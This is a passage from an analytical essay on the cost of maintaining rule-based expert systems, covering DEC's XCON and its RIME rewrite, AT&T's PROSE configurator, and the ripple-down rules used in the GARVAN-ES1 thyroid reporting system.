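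The same total shows roughly how much the work had slowed. McDermott wrote the prototype's 250 rules in about three months, or nearly 20 a week. Over the next four years, the rule base grew by about 56 rules per person-year, or about one a week. The comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because the later figure also covers people who collected data, answered reports and edited old rules. But XCON needed their work to stay correct, and the speed of the prototype gave DEC no reason to expect it.

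Roughly half of the rules that DEC added were upkeep that improved XCON at its existing job, and half were new development that extended the job. In Bobrow and colleagues' breakdown, slightly less than 40% of the added rules made major refinements to XCON's knowledge base, and another 10% made minor improvements to its output. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended the task to things like floor layout. If the effort divided in the same way, the refinements alone took about 25 person-years.

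McDermott had needed less than one person-year to get XCON through its validation. Polit gave no figures for his judgement that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system, but for XCON it looks right by a wide margin, even excluding the work on new machines. Some of the later refinement was arguably delayed development, since XCON was unfinished in 1979, but DEC still had to pay for it after it had started to rely on the program.

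It is less clear how many people maintained the rules in the later 1980s. The 1987 rate of change works out to about 12 rule changes every working day. If DEC still had only five rule maintainers by then, each would have had to make and test two or three changes a day, so it presumably had more. DEC also needed trained people for other work. John McDermott says in McDermott and colleagues that the company was using four or five other expert systems by 1984. Polit describes a four-person group that split off from the XCON team to build new ones, and says that several parts of the company were competing for the few AI specialists available.

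### Where the savings figures come from

XCON's builders reported that it configured orders faster than people did and left out fewer parts. Customers paid only once their machines worked, so a missing part delayed DEC's payment as well as the customer's computer. XCON also configured similar orders in similar ways, which the technical editors had not done, so the factory could adapt its methods to those configurations. The editors kept their jobs, handled more orders and did less routine work. Bobrow and colleagues call the financial benefit significant, but they, McDermott and Polit give no figure for it.

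The figure of $25 million a year appears in *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a Time magazine article from the second half of the 1980s. The article doesn't explain how the figure was calculated or name anyone at DEC as its source. It also gets some details slightly wrong, describing XCON as an aid to salespeople, which was XSEL's job, and dating its first use to 1981, a year too late. Lecture notes from Middlesex University, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, give the same unexplained figure and don't name who estimated it either, so they add little support.

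People also cite a figure of $40 million a year, but its origin is even less certain. It may come from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, the retrospective that Barker and O'Connor published in 1989, though that is a guess. If so, it could cover DEC's whole family of configuration programs and not just XCON. It would also come from people with a stake in the answer, since O'Connor was apparently the Dennis O'Connor who had been XCON's main sponsor inside DEC since 1979. Without a calculation behind it, the number deserves little weight. The two figures need not conflict, because DEC's sales, and XCON's share of them, changed from year to year.

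Leonard-Barton wrote about XCON in *Sloan Management Review* in 1987, and John Sviokla published a case study of its effect on DEC in *MIS Quarterly* in 1990. These are the natural places to look for an account of costs and savings.

According to the Middlesex notes, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, an average of 12,000 or 13,000 a year. At that rate, a saving of $25 million a year would be about $2,000 per order, and less in the later years if DEC was processing more orders than average by then. This is believable for a minicomputer with some 90 components, where one missing controller could hold up the whole payment, but such a rough check doesn't confirm the figure.

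The same notes give XCON's accuracy as 95 to 98%. Another common figure, from Bobrow and colleagues, is that XCON configured more than 97% of orders for VAX-11 systems. That figure measures how many orders went through XCON, whether or not it configured them correctly, so it doesn't confirm the accuracy figure. If the accuracy figure is right, upkeep raised the share of orders XCON got right from about three-quarters in 1980 to nearly all of them six years later, while DEC kept changing its products.

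### Whether the upkeep was worth it

If one person cost DEC $100,000 a year, including office space and computer time, the first 50 person-years cost $5 million, a fifth of what XCON supposedly saved in a single year. The $100,000 is an assumption, and probably high for the early 1980s. At that rate, a saving of $25 million would have paid for 250 people, and only about 15 seem to have worked on XCON in those years. Even if the published savings were 16 times too high, XCON would still have covered the cost of its staff, so the case for paying for upkeep doesn't depend on those figures being accurate.

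Bobrow and colleagues reach the same conclusion without giving numbers, calling the cost of maintenance "still high, but very worthwhile". DEC could hardly have kept the benefits without the upkeep, because a configurer without information on the current products can't complete an order for them.

Other evidence suggests that upkeep was a burden. Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON was getting harder to maintain, although it still performed satisfactorily. If each change takes longer, upkeep costs more even when DEC's products change no faster. Maintainers were also in short supply. Each took a year to train, and those who worked on XCON were unavailable for the other systems that DEC wanted to build.

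The savings figures compare XCON with having no such program, so they don't show that DEC was maintaining it sensibly. A program can earn back its upkeep many times over and still cost twice as much as a better design would. XCON's designers had expected separate, readable rules to make the knowledge easy to manage, but by 1986 it was clear that this had not made maintenance cheap.

On any plausible figures, DEC was right to pay for XCON's upkeep and to look for a cheaper way to do it. Its scale helped a great deal, because upkeep depended mainly on how often DEC changed its products and what else people asked XCON to do, while the benefit depended on how many orders XCON processed. DEC could spread the work of 15 people over more than 10,000 orders a year. A company with the same range of products but 500 orders a year would have needed almost as many maintainers. At $2,000 an order, it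 would have saved $1 million and spent $1.5 million on staff.

### After 1990

The record of what happened to XCON in the 1990s is missing. The builders' papers stop in 1989 and Sviokla's study dates from 1990, so both are too early to show whether the version in RIME, the new rule language, fully replaced the old one, when DEC last ran either program, or why it stopped. Compaq bought DEC in 1998, but that does not establish when XCON ended. Middlesex University mentions that "expensive rewriting was needed to restore the operation of the system". It gives no date and may be referring to the move to RIME.

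This fragmentary evidence doesn't show that the cost of upkeep led DEC to abandon XCON, or that XCON remained worth what it cost. The last firm observation of how well it worked dates from 1987.

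## Two rewrites meant to make the rules easier to change

XCON's builders rewrote the program in the first half of 1980, about a year after they finished the prototype, and started a second rewrite in the mid-1980s. The program already worked both times, but its builders wanted rules that were easier to understand and change.

### From 750 rules to 500

The first rewrite began when OPS5, the new version of the rule language, became available. A straight translation from OPS4 would have taken a few weeks, but McDermott and his colleagues Brigham Bell, Barbara Chessler and Tom Cooper also wanted to reorganise the rules. They spent about four person-months on the rewrite, more than a third of the effort it had taken to get XCON through validation.

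| | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| OPS4 version | about 750 |
| Tests of whether XCON had finished a subtask | −100 |
| Further lookups in the component database | −50 |
| Merging, generalising and simplifying | −150 |
| New capabilities | +25 |
| Replacements for two Lisp routines | +25 |
| OPS5 version | about 500 |

The tests, mostly the rules for closing subtasks, had turned out to be unnecessary. The lookup rules were removed because an OPS5 rule can match on just the properties it mentions. XCON could therefore fetch the whole description of a part once and keep it in working memory, whereas the OPS4 version had gone back to the database for more.

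The 150 rules in the third group resulted from growth. McDermott found redundant rules, sets of rules that a single general rule could replace, and cases of "doing easy things the hard way".

McDermott had written two of the subtasks as ordinary Lisp procedures because the experts swore they had told him everything about them. They had not told him everything, and in the new version he used rules, which made it easier to add anything that came up later.

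Merging similar rules probably helped maintainers more than the other cuts did. If four rules contain the same voltage limit, somebody has to find and edit all four when the limit changes, while a single general rule needs only one edit. Goal tests, by contrast, would not have needed editing when DEC brought out a new disk drive. The drawback of merging is that the general rule has to stay correct in all four situations.

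McDermott's team deleted 300 rules and added 50. Counting both additions and deletions, this was a churn of 47%, and drift caused little or none of it.

### Why McDermott expected more rewrites

The time the work took and the size of the result surprised McDermott. He thought a program like XCON had to grow piece by piece, as the experts objected to its mistakes, but that this kind of growth "is likely to result in a knowledge base that is convoluted". People fit each new rule to the existing rules without knowing what they will have to add later. Once they have most of the knowledge, they can organise it better. He didn't know how many rewrites XCON would need, but he expected more than one.

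The next six months supported him. By December 1980 XCON had about 850 rules, more than before the rewrite. Adding features while leaving the old rules almost untouched also makes the program harder to maintain later. For example, the rules for particular customers' requirements change facts that the ordinary rules then use, and someone who reads only the ordinary rules can't tell that this can happen.

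Nobody seems to have measured whether the OPS5 version was easier to maintain. DEC's new group extended it to the VAX-11/750 only a few months after it began hiring, which is some indirect evidence that the program was at least manageable. But McDermott credited the skill of the two people who did the work, and nobody tried the same job on the OPS4 version.

DEC was also looking at alternatives to rules. In early 1981 John Ulrich and Kalman Reti began a research version of XCON that stored its knowledge in frames, which are records with a named slot for each property of an object. They planned to compare its strengths and weaknesses with those of the rule-based version.

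### Easy to read, hard to change

When DEC turned to RIME, its new rule language, the trouble with XCON's rules was how they affected one another. Each rule was still quite short. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, puts the average at about six conditions. Someone who knew OPS5 could read any one rule in a minute or so.

Neumann compared XCON with three other configuration programs. He separates knowledge about products from knowledge about the sequence in which to make decisions, and XCON's rules mix the two. He prints a rule for adding a power supply to an order. It applies when the current subtask is assigning a power supply, a module of a certain class is at a known position in a cabinet, the cabinet has room for a supply, no supply is available, and the voltage and frequency of the components are known. XCON then finds a supply of that voltage and frequency and adds it.

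The rule contains one fact about DEC's products, that the power supply has to match the components' voltage and frequency. Most of the rest concerns when to act. The first condition ties the rule to a subtask, and the condition about the module's position depends on an earlier rule having recorded that position. If a maintainer reorganises the earlier subtask and XCON no longer records positions in the same form, the power-supply rule stops working, although the fact in it is still true.

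Neumann calls rules "a way of defining a process without defining control", which suits tasks where the order of the steps hardly matters. XCON depended on order, because it could avoid backtracking only by making its decisions in the right sequence. Its programmers had to produce that sequence indirectly, by adding conditions to rules and relying on the interpreter to choose more specific rules over general ones. Drawing on a recent analysis of XCON's code, Neumann reports that they had used "diverse tricks" over the years and were finding it harder and harder to make rules fire in the proper order.

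A programmer could give a rule an extra condition that is always true, so that the rule counts as more specific and runs first. A maintainer who later removes the condition as redundant will unintentionally change the order in which the rules run.

Some rules also did several jobs. Neumann reports that when developers changed such a rule, they couldn't be sure of its original purpose. The 1980 rewrite may have contributed to this, since it deliberately replaced groups of specific rules with general ones. A general rule saves edits as long as the situations it covers stay alike. If DEC changed one of the products and not the others, someone would have to split the rule up again.

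Stefik (1995), in a textbook on knowledge systems, puts the most emphasis on interactions between distant parts of the configuration task. XCON committed to each decision as it went, so early subtasks had to check for conflicts with later ones. PUT-UB-MODULE-6, the multiplexer rule, belongs to the third stage but looks ahead to the panels, which XCON places in the fourth. If DEC changed how panels fit into cabinets, a maintainer might correct every rule in the panel stage and still miss this one.

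The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of subtasks. XCON had 84 subtasks in 1980, which makes 3,486 pairs in which the earlier subtask might have to anticipate the later one. Stefik says the number of subtasks grew to several hundred. With 300, there would be 44,850 pairs, nearly 13 times as many. Most pairs would not interact, but a maintainer would have to know which ones did.

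### How one edit can disable another rule

This example is invented, but it uses OPS's actual preference for the more specific rule. Suppose DEC sells a disk controller that runs hot and needs a heat shield, and XCON has two rules for placing modules.

- **Rule A:** If the subtask is placing modules, a module is next in line, and a backplane has room for it, then put the module in the backplane.
- **Rule B:** If the subtask is placing modules, a module is next in line, a backplane has room for it, and the order includes an unused heat shield for that module, then fit the shield and put the module in the backplane.

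When the hot controller is next in line, both rules match. Rule A matches three items in working memory: the subtask marker, the module and the backplane. Rule B matches the same three plus the shield, so the interpreter selects Rule B. For other modules, only Rule A matches. Neither rule refers to the other, and nobody has written down that Rule B must take precedence.

DEC then releases modules that draw more current, and a cabinet can now run out of power before it runs out of slots. A maintainer therefore adds a condition to Rule A that requires a power supply with enough spare capacity. Rule A's match now includes the power supply, and Rule B's includes the shield. Neither match contains all the items in the other, so the preference for the more specific rule no longer applies, and OPS uses its other ways of breaking ties.

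Suppose those favour Rule A. XCON then puts the hot controller in without its shield. The controller is no longer next in line, so Rule B no longer matches. If power is short, the controller should not go in at all, and Rule A doesn't match. Rule B still matches, because nobody added the power condition to it, so it runs only in this case.

Both rules still look correct in English, and a test on ordinary orders would find nothing wrong. The fault appears only in orders with the hot controller, which include an extra heat shield that plant staff may not ask about.

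In 1980 a subtask had about eight rules, and a maintainer could have read them all before editing one. With 6,200 rules and 300 subtasks, the average would be about 20. A maintainer who read those 20 would find the problem with Rule B, but would miss a look-ahead rule that belonged to a different stage.

### What RIME imposed

RIME was partly a language and partly a set of instructions for writing rules in it. Stefik's account draws on *The Taming of R1* (van de Brug, Bachant and McDermott, 1986) and *RIME* (Bachant, 1988). McDermott was therefore helping with the kind of further rewrite he had forecast five years earlier.

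RIME grouped rules with a common purpose into problem spaces, each of which corresponded to a subtask. XCON already had subtasks, but only as names in the rules' conditions, and RIME made them an explicit part of the program. Stefik's examples are selecting a device, selecting a container for a component, and selecting a location inside the container. The rules for these processes were scattered and sometimes duplicated in the old XCON, so RIME named each process and put its rules in one place.

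Programmers could also assign a standard method to a problem space. Neumann gives a simplified version of a common one:

1. Propose the actions that might serve the current goal.
2. Eliminate the less suitable ones.
3. Apply the action that remains.
4. Evaluate the result, then either repeat the steps or leave the problem space.

RIME supplied the rules that kept these steps in order, so programmers no longer had to enforce the order with extra conditions. It also had templates for the permitted types of rule. All rules that proposed an action, for example, would have the same form, so a maintainer could tell from a rule's form what it was for.

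Under this scheme, Rule A would propose an ordinary placement and Rule B a placement with a shield. A separate rule in the second step would eliminate ordinary placements for any module that needs a shield. When DEC introduced the high-power modules, the maintainer would add one more rule there to eliminate any placement without enough power. Rules A and B would stay as they were, and both faults in the example would disappear.

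The method resembles the propose-and-test design that McDermott had abandoned in 1979, in that RIME brought back a separate stage for judging proposals. Stefik says XCON already worked roughly this way when it arranged Unibus modules, generating whole combinations before choosing one. It had made most other decisions without such a stage. The separate stage was mainly meant to help the people who had to find and change the reason for a decision.

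Explicit modules should also help people specialise. A new maintainer might learn the rules for choosing containers first and leave cables to somebody else. This would have helped DEC, which needed about a year to train each person, but only if the modules were independent enough for a specialist to edit one safely. RIME could not make them fully independent. A hardware module and its connection panel compete for room in a cabinet whatever language the rules are in, so the new version still had to look ahead for such conflicts, though it did so in a fixed place where a maintainer would know to look.

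Bachant describes RIME as preliminary work towards a knowledge-acquisition tool, a program for getting specialists' knowledge into the system. She writes that although XCON performed well in daily use, the understanding of its task still appeared too incomplete for building such a tool. In other words, after eight years and thousands of rules, DEC still lacked a general description of configuration that was good enough to design the tool.

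### Whether RIME made changes cheaper

In 1987, Soloway and colleagues set out to evaluate the "potential for enhanced maintainability" of XCON-in-RIME. DEC was still writing the new version, so they could not have compared several years of upkeep on the two programs. They may have tried some changes on the finished parts, but they report no saving in hours or reduction in errors in their abstract. Bachant, one of the three, was also developing RIME. Their assessment is best read as an informed argument that RIME should make XCON easier to maintain.

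Later accounts add little. Stefik, writing eight years after the assessment, describes what RIME was intended to do but gives no results. In 1993 Wright and colleagues, who chose a different representation for AT&T's configurator, still named the upkeep of production rules as XCON's most serious drawback. But they relied on what Bachant had written in 1988, so their judgment is little evidence of how RIME worked in practice.

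Other researchers agreed with DEC about the cause of the problem. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, describe XCON's maintenance as a "nightmare" and blame rules whose functions nobody had specified. Their system, CLASP, requires every rule to call a named operation and keeps the different ways of carrying out that operation separate from the rule.

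For each operation in CLASP, the programmer also states a policy for choosing among those ways. In Yen and colleagues' example of displaying a car's status, a driver whose tire and brake fluid are both low should get both warnings, so an interpreter that always selects a single match would be wrong. For other operations, the interpreter should choose the most specific method. Yen and colleagues demonstrated the benefits of CLASP on a simple example, not on a large rule base that people had maintained for years.

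Neumann doubted that any rule language was the right answer. He called RIME a partial remedy and thought a configuration program should be built around a hierarchy of possible configurations, with rules in a minor role. He pointed to SICONFEX, which Siemens developed in 1985 to configure the operating system of its process-control computers. It was about as large as a system of several thousand rules but used rules for only some of its knowledge. His view deserves somewhat less weight because he was helping to develop PLAKON, a tool based on this approach. SICONFEX was also too new to show whether its design would make ten years of changes easier.

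The best measured evidence comes from ordinary software. In *System structure and software maintenance performance*, Gibson and Senn improved an old, badly structured system in two stages, then had experienced programmers carry out a set of maintenance tasks on the three resulting versions. The improvements reduced both the total time the tasks took and ripple-effect errors, in which a change in one place breaks something elsewhere, as the edit to Rule A did.

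The system in the experiment was not rule-based, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to XCON. The experiment still makes the promised benefits of RIME more believable, because it shows that restructuring alone can make the same changes quicker and safer. DEC could have run a similar test by having maintainers make the same 20 product changes in both versions and recording their hours and mistakes.

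### Rule counts after RIME

We can't settle the question from DEC's rule counts either. Stefik, citing *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, reports that in 1989 XCON had about 17,500 rules and more than 31,000 component descriptions, and that DEC modified about 40% of the knowledge base each year. If the rule count covers XCON alone, the number of rules nearly tripled in about two years, after growing by 800 or 900 a year for most of the decade.

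That is possible, but two other explanations are more likely. The retrospective covers a group of configuration systems, so the total may include rules from the others. RIME may also have increased the count by splitting single rules into separate ones that propose, eliminate and apply.

The annual churn figure fell from 50% in 1987 to 40% in 1989, but the number of changed rules it implies more than doubled, from 3,100 (50% of 6,200) to 7,000 (40% of 17,500). If the larger total covers several programs, or if RIME divided the knowledge into smaller pieces, the two percentages don't measure the same thing, and we can't tell from them whether maintainers had more work or less.

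### Rate of change and effort per change

Upkeep on the rules depends partly on how often the world changes and partly on how much work each change takes. As a formula:

*hours a year = product changes a year × rules edited per product change × hours per rule edit*

A rewrite can lower the second and third terms but not the first, which depends on DEC's engineers and customers. Merging duplicate rules reduces the number of edits, and a clearer structure reduces the time spent finding the right rule and testing the result.

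If each edit affects a different rule, the churn rate is the number of rule edits divided by the number of rules, so it doesn't separate these terms. It also omits hours. The figures in the next table are invented, apart from the 6,200 rules, and assume that a full-time person works 1,760 hours a year.

| | Before a rewrite | After a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Product changes a year | 600 | 600 |
| Rules edited per product change | 5 | 3 |
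| Hours per rule edit | 8 | 6 |
| Hours a year | 24,000 | 10,800 |
| Full-time people needed | 14 | 6 |
| Rules in total | 6,200 | 3,600 |
| Churn rate | 48% | 50% |

The rewrite in this example cuts the work by more than half, and the churn rate goes up slightly because the rule base is smaller. Anyone who judged the rewrite by churn would conclude that it had failed. A rewrite that divided the same knowledge into more rules could lower the churn rate without saving any time.

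The formula also covers only work on the rules. If RIME had halved the work of the five rule maintainers in DEC's original group of 12, it would have reduced the whole group's work by about a fifth. Somebody would still have had to find out that a new module needed more current, whatever language the rule was written in.

Growth in the rule base also gradually cancels the gain. At 850 new rules a year, 6,200 rules would double in a little over seven years. If half the rules still changed every year, the number of changes would double too, offsetting DEC's halving of the effort per change. This is a good reason to take McDermott's forecast of repeated rewrites seriously, even if each rewrite succeeds.

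Each later rewrite is also a bigger job. At the 1980 pace of 750 rules in four person-months, rewriting 6,200 rules would take about 33 person-months. That estimate is probably too low, because the plants needed the old XCON to stay current while DEC wrote the new one. At about 60 rule changes a week, any part of XCON already moved to RIME could soon be out of date, and the team would have to make many of the same changes twice. The first rewrite avoided most of this because it took only a few months, during which the old program grew by only about 20 rules.

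DEC had some control over the rate of change through its products rather than its software. Stefik points out that configuration depends on the earlier job of designing a set of parts that people can combine systematically. An unusual connection panel can require new rules in several subtasks, and an engineer who knew this could sometimes have avoided such a panel.

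## AT&T's PROSE configurator: similar rates of change without production rules

XCON and its planned successor both used production rules, so we can't tell from DEC's record how much of the upkeep came from the rules and how much from the products. PROSE (Product Offerings Expertise), a configurator without production rules, is a useful comparison. AT&T's equipment division began using it in 1990 to handle orders for telephone switching and transmission equipment. Wright and colleagues, who built it, report that the rate of change "for certain products" approached the 40 to 50% a year they had read about for XCON. They give no counts and say the rate varied, so PROSE as a whole probably changed more slowly.

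The first product in PROSE was the DACS IV-2000, which connected digital telephone lines. A full installation was a row of nine seven-foot frames, called bays, each with up to four shelves of electronics. There were 13 types of bay, and the shelves could hold different plug-in boards, called circuit packs. Together, these options allowed perhaps 100,000 configurations or more. A full installation could easily cost over a million dollars.

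AT&T's official record of each product was a set of engineering drawings. Not everyone could read them, so staff copied the ordering information into paper guides, spreadsheets and small programs on personal computers. These copies often stopped matching the drawings, and AT&T built PROSE mainly to replace them with a single source.

### Descriptions of parts, separate from the steps

Wright and colleagues wrote PROSE's product knowledge in C-Classic, a description logic from AT&T Bell Laboratories. A description logic is a language for defining classes and working out what belongs to each. In C-Classic, a class is called a *concept*, such as "DS1 shelf", and a member of the class is called an *individual*, such as one shelf on a particular order. Individuals have *roles*, which are properties such as the number of circuit packs of a certain kind.

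These descriptions contain almost nothing about when to do what, since a conventional program handles the steps. To quote a price, the program looks for a configuration that needs only one bay, then one that needs two, and so on until it finds a size that works. A maintainer can therefore change a limit on a shelf without knowing when the search will use it.

C-Classic does have rules, but they work differently from XCON's. Each rule belongs to a concept and adds a description to every individual under that concept. When several rules apply, they all fire, so the interpreter never has to choose between matches. Editing one rule therefore can't cause another applicable rule to be skipped, as happened in the earlier example when the hot disk controller lost its heat shield.

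### Seven slots and two kinds of pack

The DS1 shelf, whose description Wright and colleagues print, serves lines that carry 24 telephone circuits each. It has seven slots, and two kinds of pack compete for them: DS1 packs, which handle the lines, and monitoring packs, which check the signals. The description starts by making the DS1 shelf a kind of shelf, so it inherits everything in the general description of shelves. It then sets ranges: 0 to 224 lines, 0 to 7 DS1 packs, 0 to 7 monitoring packs, and at most one common pack, a bundle of power and interface circuits. Two rules connect these numbers:

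- DS1 packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs
- DS1 packs = (lines ÷ 28) − common packs

Suppose an engineer asks for 224 lines and one common pack. The second rule gives 224 ÷ 28 − 1 = 7 DS1 packs, which fill the shelf. The engineer then asks for two monitoring packs. C-Classic now classifies the shelf as a DS1 shelf with a known number of monitoring packs, so the first rule fires and adds a limit of five DS1 packs.

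Seven packs contradict the limit of five, so C-Classic reports an error. PROSE turns the error into a message for the engineer, who decides what to give up. To keep both monitoring packs, the engineer has to cut the lines to 168, since 168 ÷ 28 − 1 = 5.

The same contradiction would have appeared if the engineer had asked for the monitoring packs first. C-Classic also records which conclusions depend on which inputs, so withdrawing the monitoring packs removes the limit of five and leaves the rest of the order unchanged.

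The same descriptions can test a configuration worked out by hand. Customers sometimes sent AT&T their own lists of materials, and a clerk could type one into PROSE to check whether it was valid. XCON had no such test for a finished configuration.

### When the shelf changes

Suppose AT&T redesigns the shelf to have eight slots. A maintainer finds the description and changes the 7 in the first rule to an 8. PROSE's separate interfaces for price quotes, engineering and customers' own lists all use this description, so they get the new rule at once.

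When the maintainer loads the edited knowledge base, C-Classic checks the descriptions against one another. If someone has defined a larger model as a DS1 shelf with exactly eight DS1 packs, but the general description still allows only 0 to 7, C-Classic flags the conflict before PROSE takes an order. Wright and colleagues compare this to programming in a strongly typed language, where the compiler catches many mistakes before the program runs.

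But many mistakes don't produce a contradiction, so the check misses them. In the redesign, the maintainer also has to change the range of 0 to 7 for DS1 packs. If the maintainer forgets, the shelf has two upper limits, eight from the rule and seven from the range. Any number up to seven satisfies both, so C-Classic detects no contradiction, and PROSE still rejects an eighth DS1 pack even though the shelf has room for it.

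C-Classic also can't check whether a description still matches the product. If AT&T removed a slot and nobody told the maintainers, every check would pass and PROSE would accept orders that the factory couldn't assemble. Testing a customer's own list wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test uses the same stale description. Having one source is a small drawback here, because under the old arrangement a paper guide that disagreed with a spreadsheet might have made somebody look at the drawing.

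Some of the limits came from company policy rather than the hardware. Marketing had imposed some of these, and others made a product easier to order or cheaper to manufacture. Nobody could confirm them by examining a shelf, and a policy change could make one outdated even if the equipment stayed the same.

AT&T relied on people to compare the descriptions with the products. A product expert usually joined the developers when they inspected the C-Classic code, and often cleared up misunderstandings. Wright and colleagues found that experts from various backgrounds could follow the code with a little help, an advantage over a language that someone would have to translate for them. But an expert who hasn't heard about a design change will approve the old description. The original description can also be wrong. Bench-Capon, Coenen and colleagues, in *Two Aspects of the Validation and Verification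 of Knowledge-Based Systems*, complain that builders often analyse a field too superficially to capture its real structure.

### How good the evidence is

A team of seven delivered the first release of PROSE in eight months, measured between the recorded dates of the first contact with customers (1 January 1990) and the first order (30 August). That period excludes the work on C-Classic, which already existed. AT&T had also been working on configurators since 1988, according to McGuinness's handbook chapter *Configuration*, from the early 2000s. Eight months is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to start from nothing.

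Wright and colleagues say later configurators took "a fraction" of the time, but don't give hours. McGuinness counts at least 17 systems, which gives the claim some support, and says developers needed little help from researchers after the first. The knowledge base made up only 15% of the DACS IV-2000 configurator, and most of the rest, apart from the user interface, could be reused for other products.

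The clearest measurement is of order times. Before PROSE, a manually prepared DACS IV-2000 specification generally took seven to 14 days to reach the factory. The conference paper lists faster processing among the benefits AT&T expected. In a longer version published in *AI Magazine* later in 1993, Wright and colleagues reported that order times had fallen to between 5% and 20% of what they had been. A 14-day order would then take between about 17 hours and just under three days. They don't say how many orders they measured. They also expected to shorten the time from a design change to a correct knowledge base, which matters more for upkeep, but they didn't measure it.

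Their best evidence on maintenance is a single case. Soon after the first release, AT&T made "rather sweeping changes" to the DACS IV-2000, under the name Generic 2. The developers handled all of them in the knowledge base, without changing the software layers above it. This is a good result for the design, but they don't report how many descriptions they edited, how long it took or how many mistakes they made. A different request, from some customers who wanted to see only certain classes of configuration, did require small changes to the search program.

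The remaining evidence comes from the builders' experience. Wright and colleagues say consistency checking made PROSE easier to maintain and improved its output. McGuinness reports a consensus that the approach makes maintenance much easier, but she had helped develop the Classic family of languages, so she was not neutral. PROSE's long use is more persuasive. By 1998 it had configured over $4 billion worth of equipment (McGuinness and Wright, 1998, *Conceptual modelling for configuration*), and some of its configurators were still in use ten years after the work began, so AT&T could evidently afford the upkeep.

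The language alone wasn't enough to achieve this. McGuinness and Patel-Schneider (1998) write in *Usability Issues in Knowledge Representation Systems* that AT&T would have dropped the project without a special tool for entering product knowledge. The tool let people who knew the products update a configurator without seeing C-Classic. It was possible to build because generally only certain classes gained new subclasses as products evolved. This is some evidence that changes to a configurator are concentrated in a few places, though nobody has shown this directly for XCON.

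PROSE also needed a way to explain its conclusions, so that help-desk staff could tell a customer why a part was in an order. McGuinness says the configurators "faced extinction" without one. Similar explanations might have spared DEC some of the mistaken problem reports about XCON.

### Other people's deadlines

Wright and colleagues considered the timing of changes, which they didn't control, a bigger problem than the rate. Designers and customers decided when a product would change, and AT&T couldn't take valid orders for a new feature through PROSE until somebody had described it. The maintainers' deadline was therefore the product's release date, regardless of their other work.

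After a release, a configurator is out of date for as long as an update takes, minus the notice its maintainers get. If an update to PROSE takes four weeks and its maintainers learn of the change one week before the release, PROSE is wrong or incomplete for three weeks. A better notation shortens the update, while earlier notice lets the work start sooner. In this example, halving the work would reduce the three weeks to one, and five weeks' notice would reduce them to zero.

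Wright and colleagues recommended early notice from designers as one remedy, though they don't say how much notice they got or how often a change surprised them. They were also looking at ways to connect PROSE to the software in which AT&T's designers recorded their work, which would have helped with the other remedy, a single authoritative source. The engineering drawings were still the official source, and people built PROSE's knowledge base by reading one section of them and rewriting it in C-Classic. This gave AT&T one good copy in place of many, but somebody still had to update it when the drawings changed.

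AT&T's maintainers could realistically get early notice of changes because they worked for the same company as the designers. People who maintain legal knowledge bases have no such arrangement with a legislature. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) say that the law changes at "irregular and unpredictable intervals" and that the resulting trouble has limited the practical use of these systems.

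### Which part of XCON's burden came from its rules

PROSE suggests that production rules caused only part of the difficulty of maintaining R1. Later writers on configuration have tended to blame the rules. Anselma and Magro, for example, say that configurators like R1 are not effective, particularly when people have to maintain them. That judgment is too harsh, since DEC relied on R1 for years.

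The rate of change came mostly from the products. AT&T's PROSE used no production rules, yet some of its product knowledge changed nearly as fast as XCON's. At both companies, someone had to learn about each new part, find out what it required and describe it correctly before customers ordered it. AT&T would have needed people to do much the same work as DEC's data collectors and process staff.

The production-rule notation, however, did create extra work in making rules fire in the right order, and a risk that editing one rule would disable another. C-Classic removed most of this work and risk. DEC hoped to reduce them with RIME while keeping production rules.

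The size of the saving is hard to judge because PROSE's task was also easier in some ways. Wright and colleagues describe PROSE as moderately sized, and each product had its own knowledge base, while XCON kept thousands of rules for many computers in one program. A maintainer who edited the DACS IV-2000 description had little reason to worry about mobile-phone equipment. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from dividing the knowledge by product. DEC could have tried this with production rules, though its computers shared many components and would have been harder to separate.

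## Laboratory rules maintained by the experts who use them

DEC's engineers explained what had changed in their products, and a separate group turned the explanations into rules. In some hospital laboratories, the pathologists, the doctors who interpret test results, write and correct the rules themselves, using a method called ripple-down rules. Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney devised the method in the late 1980s, after an ordinary rule-based system proved hard to maintain.

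### GARVAN-ES1

That system, GARVAN-ES1, added comments to thyroid test reports to help family doctors manage their patients. It went into routine use in 1984 and handled about 6,000 reports a year. Its developers were still maintaining it in 1989, according to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009).

GARVAN-ES1 was only about a tenth of XCON's size, but Gaines and Compton (1995) say in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it had become difficult to maintain. Its developers had built it up in use to some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, and they could add only about two rules a day.

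As in XCON, changing one rule can break others, so somebody has to recheck those rules after each repair. The repaired rule is also often longer than before.

Compton's group had the same difficulty with experts as McDermott. According to Richards, the pathologists made a recommendation about a case and, if asked, pointed to features that justified it. They could not give a general account of how they reached their conclusions, and the features they mentioned varied with the case. Compton's group therefore designed a method in which experts only have to point to the features of a case that justify their conclusion.

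### How an exception works

Ripple-down rules form a branching chain. Each rule can have a link to the rule to try next if its conditions hold, and another link to follow if they don't. The program follows the links to the end and gives the conclusion of the last rule whose conditions held, so every case ends up under exactly one rule. If the conclusion is wrong, the repair goes as follows:

1. The expert supplies the right conclusion.
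2. The program displays the new case beside the stored case that led somebody to write the faulty rule.
3. The expert picks one or more features that distinguish the new case from the stored one.
4. The program attaches a new rule, with those features as its conditions, as an exception to the old rule. It stores the new case with the new rule.

The old rule stays the same, and the exception can change the conclusion only for cases where that rule would otherwise have applied.

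Gaines and Compton illustrate the method with real thyroid cases, three of which appear below. T3 is a thyroid hormone, FTI is an estimate of how much of the other main thyroid hormone is available to the body, and TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The diagnoses are code numbers.

| | Case 2 | Case 25 | Case 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | low | low | low |
| FTI | low | low | low |
| TSH | normal | high | high |
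| Patient recorded as sick | yes | no | yes |
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 11 | 15 |

Case 2 falls under a rule that gives diagnosis 32 if T3 and FTI are both low. Case 25 meets the same conditions, but its correct diagnosis is 11. Because TSH is high in case 25 and normal in case 2, the rule gets an exception that gives diagnosis 11 if TSH is high.

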